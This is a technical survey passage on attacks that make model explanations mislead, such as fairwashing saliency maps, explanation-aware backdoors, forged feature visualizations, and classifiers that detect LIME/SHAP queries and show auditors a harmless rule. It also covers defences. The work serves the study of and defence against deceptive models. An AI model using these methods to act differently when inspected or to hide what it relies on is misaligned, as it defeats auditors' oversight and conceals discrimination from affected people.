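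## Models changed so that their explanations mislead

To train a network to highlight the regions that people have marked as relevant, developers use a loss with two parts, one for the predictions and one for the explanation maps. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that attackers forge explanations with the same kind of loss. They ask whether such guided training stops a model from relying on the wrong features or sometimes just teaches it to display the right ones. A supplier with something to hide can deliberately train a model to highlight the right features while it relies on others. The supplier can change the explanations of all inputs at once, including future ones, whereas an outsider has to alter photographs one by one.

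### Fine-tuning against the explanation

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex. Removing the bias would take work, so he fine-tunes the model until its explanations no longer show those two features, and submits the result to the regulator. He minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{D};\,w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(\mathcal{D}_{\text{fool}};\,w, w_0)$$

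Here $w_0$ stands for the original weights and $\mathcal{L}_C$ for the ordinary classification loss on the training data. $\mathcal{L}_F$ falls as the explanations approach what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Heo and colleagues tried four versions of $\mathcal{L}_F$:

- *Location fooling* pulls every map towards one fixed mask, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. For the income classifier, the mask gives race and sex a score of zero.
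- *Top-k fooling* and *center-mass fooling* pursue the same goals as Ghorbani's attacks of those names, measured against the original model's maps.
- *Active fooling* swaps the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "elephant" highlights a fire truck.

They applied these to three standard image networks, using the ImageNet training set. They counted a map as fooled if it met a threshold they chose by experiment for each version. The table gives the percentage of fooled maps for ResNet50 on 10,000 validation pictures and the network's accuracy, which was 76.1% before the manipulation.

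| Version | Method attacked | Grad-CAM maps fooled | LRP maps fooled | Gradient maps fooled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 73.0 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| Top-k | LRP | 46.3 | 61.5 | 19.3 | 73.7 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 99.9 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 74.7 |
| Center-mass | LRP | 66.4 | 63.3 | 50.3 | 73.4 |
| Center-mass | Grad-CAM | 67.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 74.7 |

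On one of the three networks, an attack on LRP also fools many maps from methods it didn't target, but an attack on Grad-CAM hardly affects the others. This asymmetry is weaker on the other two networks. On VGG19, for example, center-mass fooling aimed at Grad-CAM also fooled 66.3% of LRP maps. Heo and colleagues computed the LRP and gradient maps at a late layer, close to the one Grad-CAM uses, which may have helped the attacks transfer. They could not fully explain the asymmetry.

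Heo and colleagues report that manipulating a network lowered its accuracy by around two percentage points. The loss ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points across all 24 manipulated networks. A regulator who never saw the original network could not measure this loss, because they would not know the original accuracy.

The success of active fooling depended much more on the network. On 200 test pictures that combined elephants and fire trucks, attacking LRP swapped about 95% of the LRP maps on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50, and none on DenseNet121.

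Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning might have changed the network's reasoning along with its maps, which would make the new maps accurate. They disturbed parts of each picture in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell. When the order came from the original maps, the scores of the original and the manipulated DenseNet121 fell almost identically, so both networks apparently still relied on the same regions. When the order came from the manipulated maps, the scores fell more slowly than with a random order, so these maps misrepresented what the manipulated network relied on. A result worse than random is expected here, because the maps came from top-k fooling, which deliberately reduces the importance shown for the most important pixels.

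Adding noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation, and training the network to resist adversarial examples did not prevent it. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. A visually convincing result lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) by about ten points, which a buyer might well notice.

A clerk would also notice if every heat map highlighted the edges of the picture. The same trick is much harder to notice with a table of applicants' data, because a low score for "sex" seems to show that the model doesn't discriminate by sex.

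### Freedom outside the data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why a model can keep its outputs while its explanations change completely. Suppose that every data point satisfies $x_2 = x_1$ and that a model computes $f(x) = x_1$. Now consider

$$f_k(x) = x_1 + k\,(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \nabla f_k = (1-k,\; k)$$

The bracket is always zero on the data, so $f_k$ gives the same output for every $k$, and all versions have the same accuracy on such data. But the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $k = 0$, $(0, 1)$ at $k = 1$, and $(-999, 1000)$ at $k = 1000$.

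The data in this example lie on a line in a plane, and training fixes the model's slope only along that line. Real pictures probably occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel values, the data manifold. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions and the full space has $D$, training leaves $D - d$ directions free at each point. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier that agrees with it everywhere on the manifold and whose explanation $h$ satisfies

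$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

The proof sets the slope in each free direction to the target value, so those directions contribute no error. After rescaling, the error in each of the other $d$ directions is at most 1. If 1,000-dimensional data lay on a 20-dimensional surface, the bound would be 20/1,000, or 0.02. The proof covers gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and one version of LRP. It shows that the second classifier exists but doesn't give a method for finding it with a neural network.

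Their credit example shows how a bank could use this. A linear model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and then adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient changes from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender's share of the summed absolute values drops from 90% to less than 0.1%.

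Gender still has a weight of 0.9, but the other two bars in the chart are far larger. For an applicant with an income of 1, income contributes 400.1 and taxes contribute −400, so an auditor who knew about the tax rule could add the two and find that together they contribute only 0.1. To take the weight off gender altogether, the bank would need a feature that duplicates gender, such as "Mr" or "Ms" on the application form.

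The trick also requires taxes to be exactly 40% of income. If an applicant's taxes differed from that by just 0.001, the extra term would change the score by 1, more than gender contributes. Noise in real data therefore limits how large the bank can make the extra term without changing its decisions.

For image networks, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a copy $\tilde g$ of the original $g$ with the loss

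$$\sum_i \|g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\|^2$$

and chose a target map in the shape of the number 42. On test pictures from three small datasets, the structural similarity between the manipulated maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network fooled plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and integrated gradients, so agreement between related methods is weak evidence that a map is honest.

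### What a redundant feature deserves

One could object that the manipulated model's explanation in the two-feature example is accurate. At $k = 1$ the model depends only on $x_2$, and its gradient shows this. If the two features are always equal, the data give no reason to prefer $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ as the attribution, and it is hard to say what a truthful explanation would be.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the explanation onto the directions in which data actually vary. In the example, that means replacing a gradient $(a, b)$ by its component along the line $x_1 = x_2$:

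$$P\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \frac{a+b}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For every $k$, $(1-k, k)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$, including $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. In the credit example, the original and manipulated models both get $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, and gender dominates again.

The projection shows only how the output changes between inputs that could really occur, not which feature the model uses. If $x_1$ were ethnicity and $x_2$ a postcode that matched it perfectly, ethnicity would still get an attribution of 0.5 even if the model used only the postcode. That may be what an auditor looking for discriminatory effects wants, but it would mislead a lawyer who has to show that the bank used ethnicity as an input.

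The split also depends on the units. If $x_1$ were an amount in dollars and $x_2$ the same amount in cents, so that $x_2 = 100\,x_1$, the gradient $(1, 0)$ would become roughly $(0.0001, 0.01)$ after projection, and $x_2$ would get a hundred times the score of $x_1$. Every version of the model would still have the same projected gradient, so the projection protects against tampering, but it doesn't settle how much credit each of two redundant features deserves.

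With real data, the manifold also has to be estimated. For two datasets of small greyscale images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The colour images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they trained a second network to model the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe this step as expensive and challenging for ImageNet. They also trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps, but with much less success than against ordinary maps.

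### A trigger that controls the map

The manipulated models described so far always give misleading explanations, so an auditor might catch them by testing a few ordinary inputs. A backdoor avoids such detection by changing the explanation only when a trigger is present. Baniecki and Biecek describe an early version by Viering and colleagues in which the network instead gives manipulated Grad-CAM maps by default and the trigger restores the original ones.

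Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, combined control of the explanation with control of the prediction. They started from a trained network with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures carrying the trigger, a white square with a black border that covers 1.6% of the image. The loss for each picture was

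$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y;\,\theta) + \lambda\,\text{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss, dsim measures how much two maps differ, and $r_x$ is the map the attacker wants for this picture. For an ordinary picture, $r_x$ is the original network's map and $y$ is the correct class, so the network learns to behave as before. For a picture with the trigger, the attacker chooses both. This gives three variants:

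| Variant | Class taught for the trigger | Map taught for the trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Outcome with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | correct class | a square | 90.9–91.8% | 81.6–89.3% still correct |
| Red herring | "automobile" | a square, a random pattern or the original map inverted | 91.0–92.0% | 99.6–100% "automobile" |
| Full disguise | "automobile" | the original network's map | 90.9–91.9% | 99.8–100% "automobile" |

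The ranges cover three explanation methods (gradients, Grad-CAM and a propagation-based method related to LRP) and two ways of measuring the difference between maps. The last column counts only predictions. Noppel and colleagues report the quality of the maps separately, as an average distance from the target. By that measure, plain gradients were the hardest to control, because gradient maps consist of scattered dots that are difficult to turn into a solid square. One network can also hold several backdoors; in one test, four coloured shapes each produced a matching shape in the map.

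Full disguise defeats detectors that rely on explanations. SentiNet, for example, uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that most influenced the model's prediction, then pastes that region onto clean images. If their predictions change too, the region is probably a trigger. This works on an ordinary backdoor because the heat map highlights the trigger. Under full disguise, the highlighted region barely overlapped the trigger, so SentiNet pasted harmless parts of the image. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean inputs with at least 97% accuracy for the ordinary backdoor but at most 66.4% for the disguised one, where guessing gives 50%.

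Keeping the original explanation would not help an attacker in malware detection, because an analyst would see the verdict "harmless" above a list of malicious features. Noppel and colleagues therefore tried a red herring attack on a network that classifies Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which a malware author can add to an app without affecting how it works. With the trigger, the network classified all malware in the test set as harmless, and the ten features listed in the explanation were almost always the ten most common features of harmless apps.

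On apps without the trigger, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed nearly the same (0.679 before, 0.672 after). Precision fell from 0.659 to 0.574 and recall rose from 0.700 to 0.810, so the backdoored network caught more malware but raised more false alarms. A buyer with a copy of the original network might notice the extra false alarms, but the drop in precision was about as large as the variation between the ten training runs.

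### Defences against these backdoors

Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several explanation methods, since a backdoor trained against one mostly failed to fool the others. As with averaged maps, an attacker can respond by adding every method to the loss. Noppel and colleagues left that attack to later work, but it seems feasible, at least within one family of methods, because a single network fooled three gradient-based methods in experiments by Anders and colleagues. Noppel and colleagues also found that their backdoors change a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which could help a buyer detect them if a clean version is available for comparison.

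**Fine-pruning.** The buyer alternates between removing units from the network and retraining it on a small set of trusted data, hoping to stop it responding to the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger expect this to remove explanation-aware backdoors as well, but they know of no test of this and are unsure whether it works against attacks that leave the predictions unchanged. According to *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), even against ordinary backdoors, fine-pruning severely reduces accuracy when clean data are scarce and fails against attackers who have prepared for it.

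**Dropping learned normalization.** Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, looked for the place where fine-tuning stores the backdoor. Most image networks contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each channel $Z$ of the previous layer's output and then rescale it:

$$Z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{Z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

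When the network is in use, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are averages stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked networks with their originals. The other layers stayed closer to their original state when the attacker could change $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which suggests that these parameters held part of the backdoor. Their defence needs no retraining. It drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$ when the network is in use and standardizes each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch of inputs. They report that it cut the attack success rate by about 99% and the error in the explanations by 91% across the three variants.

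These are large effects, but the attackers in the experiment didn't know about the defence. Kadir and colleagues found that networks without any batch normalization are still open to attack, because the backdoor is then stored in the other weights. A supplier who expected the defence could fine-tune the network with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ already removed. Removing these parameters may also make a network that learned to work with them less accurate, and its output for one picture can then depend on which other pictures are in the batch.

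Noppel and Wressnegger found no study that examined in depth how to detect explanation-aware manipulation of models. They think that methods for detecting ordinary backdoors, such as looking for unusual weights or activations, would probably work here too.

### Poisoned explanations in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy locally and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. A participant, such as a hospital or a phone, can send tampered changes, and Kadir and colleagues mention this as one way a manipulated model can spread.

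If participants also share explanations, this creates another opening for attack. xFedAlign, the system in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make explanations consistent between participants whose data differ. Each participant trains a small surrogate of the shared model, uses it to work out which groups of features matter for each class, and sends the server a list of the top groups with their scores. The server combines the lists into a common reference and sends it back. Every participant then trains with a penalty on the distance between its own explanations and the reference.

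A malicious participant can send a false list, for example one that gives a protected feature a score of zero. xFedAlign guards against this by taking the median of the scores, or a mean that leaves out the extremes. Suppose four honest participants report 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 for a feature, and a fifth reports 0. The plain mean falls to 0.252, but the median is 0.31. Three malicious participants out of five could set the median to any value they wanted. Wasif and colleagues report that xFedAlign resists this kind of poisoning better than earlier systems and is as accurate as ordinary federated learning.

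Much depends on the server getting this step right, because the participants' training resembles the attack by Anders and colleagues. Each surrogate learns to match another model's outputs while a penalty pulls its explanation towards a given target. The penalty doesn't change the shared model's weights. If the reference were false, honest participants would train their surrogates to reproduce it, and the shared model would still use the protected feature.

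The system also relies on secure aggregation, a form of encryption whose standard version reveals only the sum of all contributions to the server. Computing a median requires the separate values, so combining the two protections requires a more complex protocol.

### Attacks on security data

Most of these experiments use images, while security software often works with tables of features, such as the length of a web address or the permissions an app requests. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tested six published attacks on SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, using data on phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent websites. All six leave the prediction unchanged. An analyst who has to justify taking down a website could receive a correct verdict with reasons that make no sense, and might dismiss the verdict.

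Mia and Pritom conclude that the attacks are effective enough to make more robust explanations urgent. However, according to their overview of what each attack requires, only two of the six are open to anyone who can submit inputs, and both are in the "hard" category. The other four require someone in an auditor's position, who can wrap the model in other code, choose the sample or tamper with the explanation software. One of these four changes the model itself to hide features from LIME, which requires access to the model and knowledge of LIME's settings. Another uses a model that recognizes an explainer's queries.

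An attacker who writes phishing pages therefore usually cannot corrupt the explanation. The Android backdoor is an exception, because once a supplier has planted it, any malware author who knows the ten web addresses can use it.

### Forged pictures of what a unit responds to

Heat maps explain one decision at a time. Researchers who want to know what a unit inside a network does in general often use feature visualization. They start from random noise and repeatedly change the image so that the unit's activation $a(x)$ rises:

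$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla a(x)$$

After enough steps, the image may show something like fur or wheels, and researchers take this as the pattern the unit detects. The search starts far from any natural picture and usually ends in an image that no camera would produce, so it mostly passes through inputs on which training does not determine the model's behavior.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues made use of this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They built small circuits into a network that treat natural and synthetic images differently. In simplified form, the manipulated unit computes

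$$a'(x) = \big(1 - s(x)\big)\,a(x) + s(x)\,b(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is close to 0 for natural pictures and close to 1 for the images that occur during the search. On natural pictures the unit works as before. A visualization follows $b$ and can show whatever the attacker likes.

They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural pictures, so a visualization can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. They proved that visualizations allow reliable conclusions only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

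An added circuit leaves traces in the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues removed that weakness in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), where fine-tuning alone does the work. One part of the loss keeps the unit's activations on natural data close to the original ones. The other reshapes the activation around the starting noise so that its gradient points to a chosen image $t$:

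$$\nabla a(x) \approx c\,(t - x)$$

Each step of the search then moves the image a fraction $\eta c$ of the remaining distance to $t$. If that fraction is 10%, less than 1% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. The researcher sees the search converge cleanly on a recognizable picture, and the network's accuracy barely changes.

Both attacks try to preserve how the unit responds to natural pictures, so an auditor can compare the visualization with the natural pictures that activate the unit most strongly. If the visualization shows flowers but those pictures all show weapons, something is wrong. The comparison needs a varied set of pictures that the supplier didn't choose, and it is little help with units whose strongest natural examples have no obvious theme.

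## Hiding a feature from LIME and SHAP

The forged feature visualizations work because a network can distinguish natural pictures from synthetic ones. This is often easier with tabular data, which makes LIME and SHAP open to a similar attack. Both methods probe a model by running it on altered copies of a real row. A model that can detect these copies can apply one rule to them and another to real applicants.

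### How a model recognizes an explainer

Suppose a row of data gives a loan applicant's age, sex (0 or 1) and years in the current job. A common version of LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so an altered copy of the row might have a sex of 0.6 and −2 years of employment. SHAP instead replaces some of the row's values with values from a background dataset. Each value may be plausible on its own, but a 22-year-old can end up with 30 years in the job.

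Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built an attack on this difference. The attacker takes a sample of real rows, perturbs them the way the explainer would, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. This detector then chooses between two rules:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real row}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

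Here $f$ is the biased rule that the company wants to use, and $\psi$ is a harmless rule that ignores the sensitive feature. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares the attack to the diesel scandal, in which car software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only then. The attack assumes that the auditor can only send inputs and see answers, since anyone who could read the code would find the detector.

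### An exact example

Take rows $(a, b, c)$ in which $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, independently of each other, and $c = a + 2b$. There are only four real rows: $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,1)$, $(0,1,2)$ and $(1,1,3)$. The model returns $a$ for these rows and $b$ for all others. To explain its answer for $(1,1,3)$ against the baseline $(0,0,0)$, SHAP needs the answers to eight mixtures of the two rows:

| Features taken from (1, 1, 3) | Row the model receives | Real row? | Answer |
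|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | yes | 0 |
| $a$ | (1, 0, 0) | no | 0 |
| $b$ | (0, 1, 0) | no | 1 |
| $c$ | (0, 0, 3) | no | 0 |
| $a, b$ | (1, 1, 0) | no | 1 |
| $a, c$ | (1, 0, 3) | no | 0 |
| $b, c$ | (0, 1, 3) | no | 1 |
| $a, b, c$ | (1, 1, 3) | yes | 1 |

The answer is 1 exactly when $b$ comes from the explained row, so the Shapley values are $(0, 1, 0)$. Yet $a$ alone determines the answer on every real row, and a model that always returned $a$ would get $(1, 0, 0)$. The calculation uses every mixture, so it has no sampling error.

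For $(1,0,1)$ the concealment is only partial. The attributions must add up to 1, the difference between the answers for this row and the baseline. Since $b$ is 0 in both rows, its attribution is 0. The answer is 1 only when $a$ and $c$ both come from the explained row, so they split the total equally and the attributions are $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If SHAP averages over all four real rows as baselines, $(1,1,3)$ gets $(0.125, 0.375, 0)$, compared with $(0.5, 0, 0)$ under the honest model. Feature $a$ still gets a quarter of the credit, all of it from the comparison with $(0,1,2)$, which has the same value of $b$.

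### Three datasets

Slack and colleagues used extreme cases, in which the biased rule used only one sensitive feature. The rule for COMPAS, which holds the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant. The rule for Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 places in the United States, used the share of white residents. The rule for German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, used gender.

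The harmless rule for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime depended on one or two columns of random zeros and ones added to the data. For German Credit, it used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanations for the 10% of rows kept for testing.

| Dataset | Features in the harmless rule | LIME | SHAP |
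|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | 2 | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | nearly all | 71% |
| German Credit | 1 | 91% | 85% |

This attack works better on LIME than on SHAP, although the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that both methods consistently produce fair-looking explanations under it. In one COMPAS example, the attack moved LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, while SHAP still gave race some weight. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference to SHAP's rule that attributions must add up, which spreads credit over several features when no single one accounts for the answer.

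SHAP's copies are also harder to recognize. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) repeated the attack and measured the detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on real rows and on copies. It was 99% for LIME's copies and between 71% and 85% for SHAP's.

When the detector mistakes a real row for a copy, the company applies the harmless rule to a real person. The models built against LIME made the same decisions as the biased rule on every test row, but those built against SHAP agreed with it on only 91% of rows for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. A random column agrees with any rule about half the time, so the 75% suggests that the detector took roughly half of the real communities for copies. The model therefore hid its bias partly by applying the biased rule less often. When *Unfooling* repeated the attack on this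 dataset, agreement was higher, at 97% to 99%.

**How accurate the detector has to be.** Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying accuracy for COMPAS, measured by F1 score. LIME kept ranking race as the top feature until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only gradually, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with nearly the same result.

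LIME's failure may look abrupt partly because the measure tracks which feature ranks first. If the harmless rule handles 60% of the copies, a linear fit gives the random column roughly 60% of the weight and race 40%. Race then no longer ranks first, but it is still visible in the full chart.

Changing the explainer's settings didn't help the auditor. The attack worked equally well across a wide range of LIME's neighbourhood widths, and with 5 or 15 clusters in SHAP's background set instead of the 10 the attacker expected. Switching explanation methods helped in one direction, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

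### Sampling closer to the data

The most direct remedy is to send the model only realistic rows. Conditional Shapley values do this by filling in the unknown features from rows that share the known ones. In the example, every query is then a real row, so the detector finds no artificial ones. But $(1,1,3)$ now gets $(0.25, 0, 0.25)$, because $c = 3$ implies $a = 1$. The method gives $c$ as much credit as $a$, although the model never uses $c$ on real rows. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, note that conditional values are controversial for this reason.

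Their own method, Neighbourhood SHAP, still mixes rows but gives more weight to background rows $x^*$ that are close to the explained row $x$:

$$w(x^*) = \exp\big(-D(x, x^*)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Mixtures of similar rows are more likely to look real, and with a small $\sigma$ two kinds of detector became significantly worse at recognizing them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues then ran the COMPAS attack on ten randomly chosen people. The random column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share than it did under ordinary SHAP.

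The exact example suggests another reason why this works. The nearest other row to $(1,1,3)$ is $(0,1,2)$, and using it as the only baseline gives attributions of $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. A detector could still recognize the mixtures $(1,1,2)$ and $(0,1,3)$, but $b$ is the same in both rows, so its attribution must be zero.

A narrow neighbourhood also changes what the explanation means. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained bicycle rentals on a hot day and found that the high temperature made a positive contribution when they compared that day with all days, but a negative one when they compared it with other hot days. Both results are correct, but an auditor checking whether a bank treats women worse than men probably wants the wider comparison.

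Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with three generators, which learn to produce realistic rows, and gave the attackers the same generators for training their detectors. Generators based on random forests or on radial basis functions (sums of bell-shaped curves) made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit. The third, a neural network called a variational autoencoder, made LIME less robust, perhaps because its settings were poorly chosen. SHAP improved most with random forests, though less than LIME did.

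Better sampling did little to protect LIME on the Communities and Crime dataset. Many of the dataset's features are population shares that must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators miss such strict relations while a detector picks them up. The relation $c = a + 2b$ is of the same kind. *Unfooling* mentions CLIME, a version of LIME in which an expert specifies such rules in advance, though it needs discrete data. CLIME would protect against the attack in the example, but not against one that uses a regularity the expert doesn't know about.

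IME, which estimates Shapley values by mixing the explained row with values from real rows, was the most robust method in these tests and did well even with its original sampling. Its mixtures can still break a strict relation between features, so a good enough detector should spot them. An attacker can also raise the detector's threshold so that the model uses the biased rule only when an input is almost certainly a real row. In the COMPAS tests, this made race appear less often in the improved methods' explanations, but still often enough to warn a regulator, since Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a few rows with the true explanation would suffice. They also want inspectors to have legal access to the training data, because a generator needs realistic rows to learn from.

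*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) lists further variants. In one, Saito and colleagues draw LIME's copies from a generative adversarial network. In another, Qiu and colleagues weight copies by their similarity to real data.

### Looking for divided behaviour

*Unfooling* keeps the explainer's unrealistic copies and uses them to catch the model. The auditor collects real rows independently of the company and records the model's answers to them. For any new input, the auditor then finds the nearest real rows and checks whether the model answered them the same way:

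$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

$d_{\text{same}}$ is a typical distance from the input to neighbours with the same answer, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is a typical distance to neighbours with a different answer. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is 3 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 1, the score is 0.25, which is suspiciously low. A model that switches rules should produce many low scores on the explainer's copies and few on real rows, so the auditor measures the gap between the two sets of scores.

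The test covered five attacks on each explainer and three models that used the sensitive feature openly. For SHAP, the open models had gaps of 0.00 or less and the attacks had gaps of at least 0.12, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold. LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even open models give odd predictions on them. The largest gap for an open model under LIME was 0.11, and the smallest for an attack was 0.12. A threshold between these values separates all eight models, but an auditor would have to choose it without seeing these results.

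The auditor can also repair the explanation by discarding suspicious copies and drawing new ones. *Unfooling* measures the repair by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features that the model used. On German Credit, the attack lowered LIME's correlation from 0.27 to 0.18, and the repair brought it back to 0.27. These values are better than they look, because when only one feature out of 25 matters, even a ranking that puts it first has a correlation of only 0.34.

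The defence needs independently collected rows and a large number of queries. *Unfooling* advises auditors to spread the queries out so that the company doesn't notice, and leaves open the case of a company that uses the harmless rule only occasionally. An informed attacker could also choose a harmless feature that is closely correlated with the sensitive one, such as a postcode that mostly matches race. The two rules would then usually give the same answer near real rows, so the auditor would have less to detect.

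### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP, hoping to keep LIME's resistance to weak detectors and SHAP's gradual failure. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. LIME alone resisted the attack up to about the same F1 score, so SHLIME's main advantage over LIME is its slower decline.

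A product is an odd choice for this purpose. If LIME assigns race exactly 0, as in the example from Slack and colleagues, the product is 0 whatever value SHAP assigns. The product of two negative values is also positive, so SHLIME's score doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against a person.

Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. An attacker who expected SHLIME could train one detector on both kinds of copies. Until someone tests SHLIME against such a detector, the result shows mainly that it resists attacks designed for other explanation methods.

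### Scoring the explanation on real rows

An auditor can also test an explanation after receiving it, commonly with quality scores that perturb features. PGI measures how much the model's output changes when the auditor perturbs the features ranked as important, and PGU measures the same for the unimportant ones. Both scores involve querying the model on synthetic rows, so an attacker can use the detector to manipulate them too.

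Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a score called AXE that uses only real rows and the model's outputs for them. For each row, AXE keeps the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the $k$ rows most similar in those features, and predicts the model's output for the row from its outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions.

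Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten models from Slack's attack and wrote the explanations by hand, each with a single feature marked as important. A good score should rank the explanation that marks the sensitive feature above those that mark the harmless ones. AXE did so for all ten models, while PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1 on AXE, and the false ones between 0.68 and 0.765. In the published algorithm, each row can be its own neighbour, which may be why a random column scored as high as 0.76 on COMPAS instead of about 0.5.

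These models sorted people entirely by race or gender, so comparing outcomes between the groups would have revealed this without any explanation. AXE with $n = 1$ is close to that comparison. A model that gives race a small weight among twenty other features would be a harder test.

Like the fidelity of a surrogate model, AXE doesn't show which of two correlated features the model uses. In the exact example, with many copies of each row, an explanation naming $b$ scores about 50%, but one naming $c$ scores 100%, the same as one naming $a$, because $c$ reveals $a$. So the postcode that weakens the test in *Unfooling* would help the attacker here too. On Communities and Crime, explanations that named some other existing feature averaged about 0.79, more than the random columns did, and some of those features may come much closer to the true one.

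### Shuffled scores

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, hide a protected feature without a detector. Their attacker sits between the model and the auditor, for example in the software that logs results, and knows each person's group. The attacker ranks people by score and goes down the list. Wherever someone from the disadvantaged group ranks directly above someone from the advantaged group, the attacker swaps their scores with a set probability. After several passes, the list contains the same scores, but many belong to different people.

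On a diabetes dataset of 520 patients, the original model gave women positive predictions 2.4 times as often as men. Five passes with a probability of 0.25 reduced this ratio to 1.08, and Khan and Khan report that SHAP's attribution for gender fell to almost zero. But other measures got worse. One that compares the groups' error rates moved from 0.03 to −0.23, where 0 means equal treatment. On German Credit, ten passes lowered the ratio between the groups from 0.90 to 0.84, further from the ideal of 1.

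More realistic sampling doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to recognize synthetic rows. But the shuffling makes each person's score depend on who else is in the batch. An auditor could submit the same person alone and then in two different groups, and compare the scores. The auditor could also check the reported scores against the decisions those people actually received.

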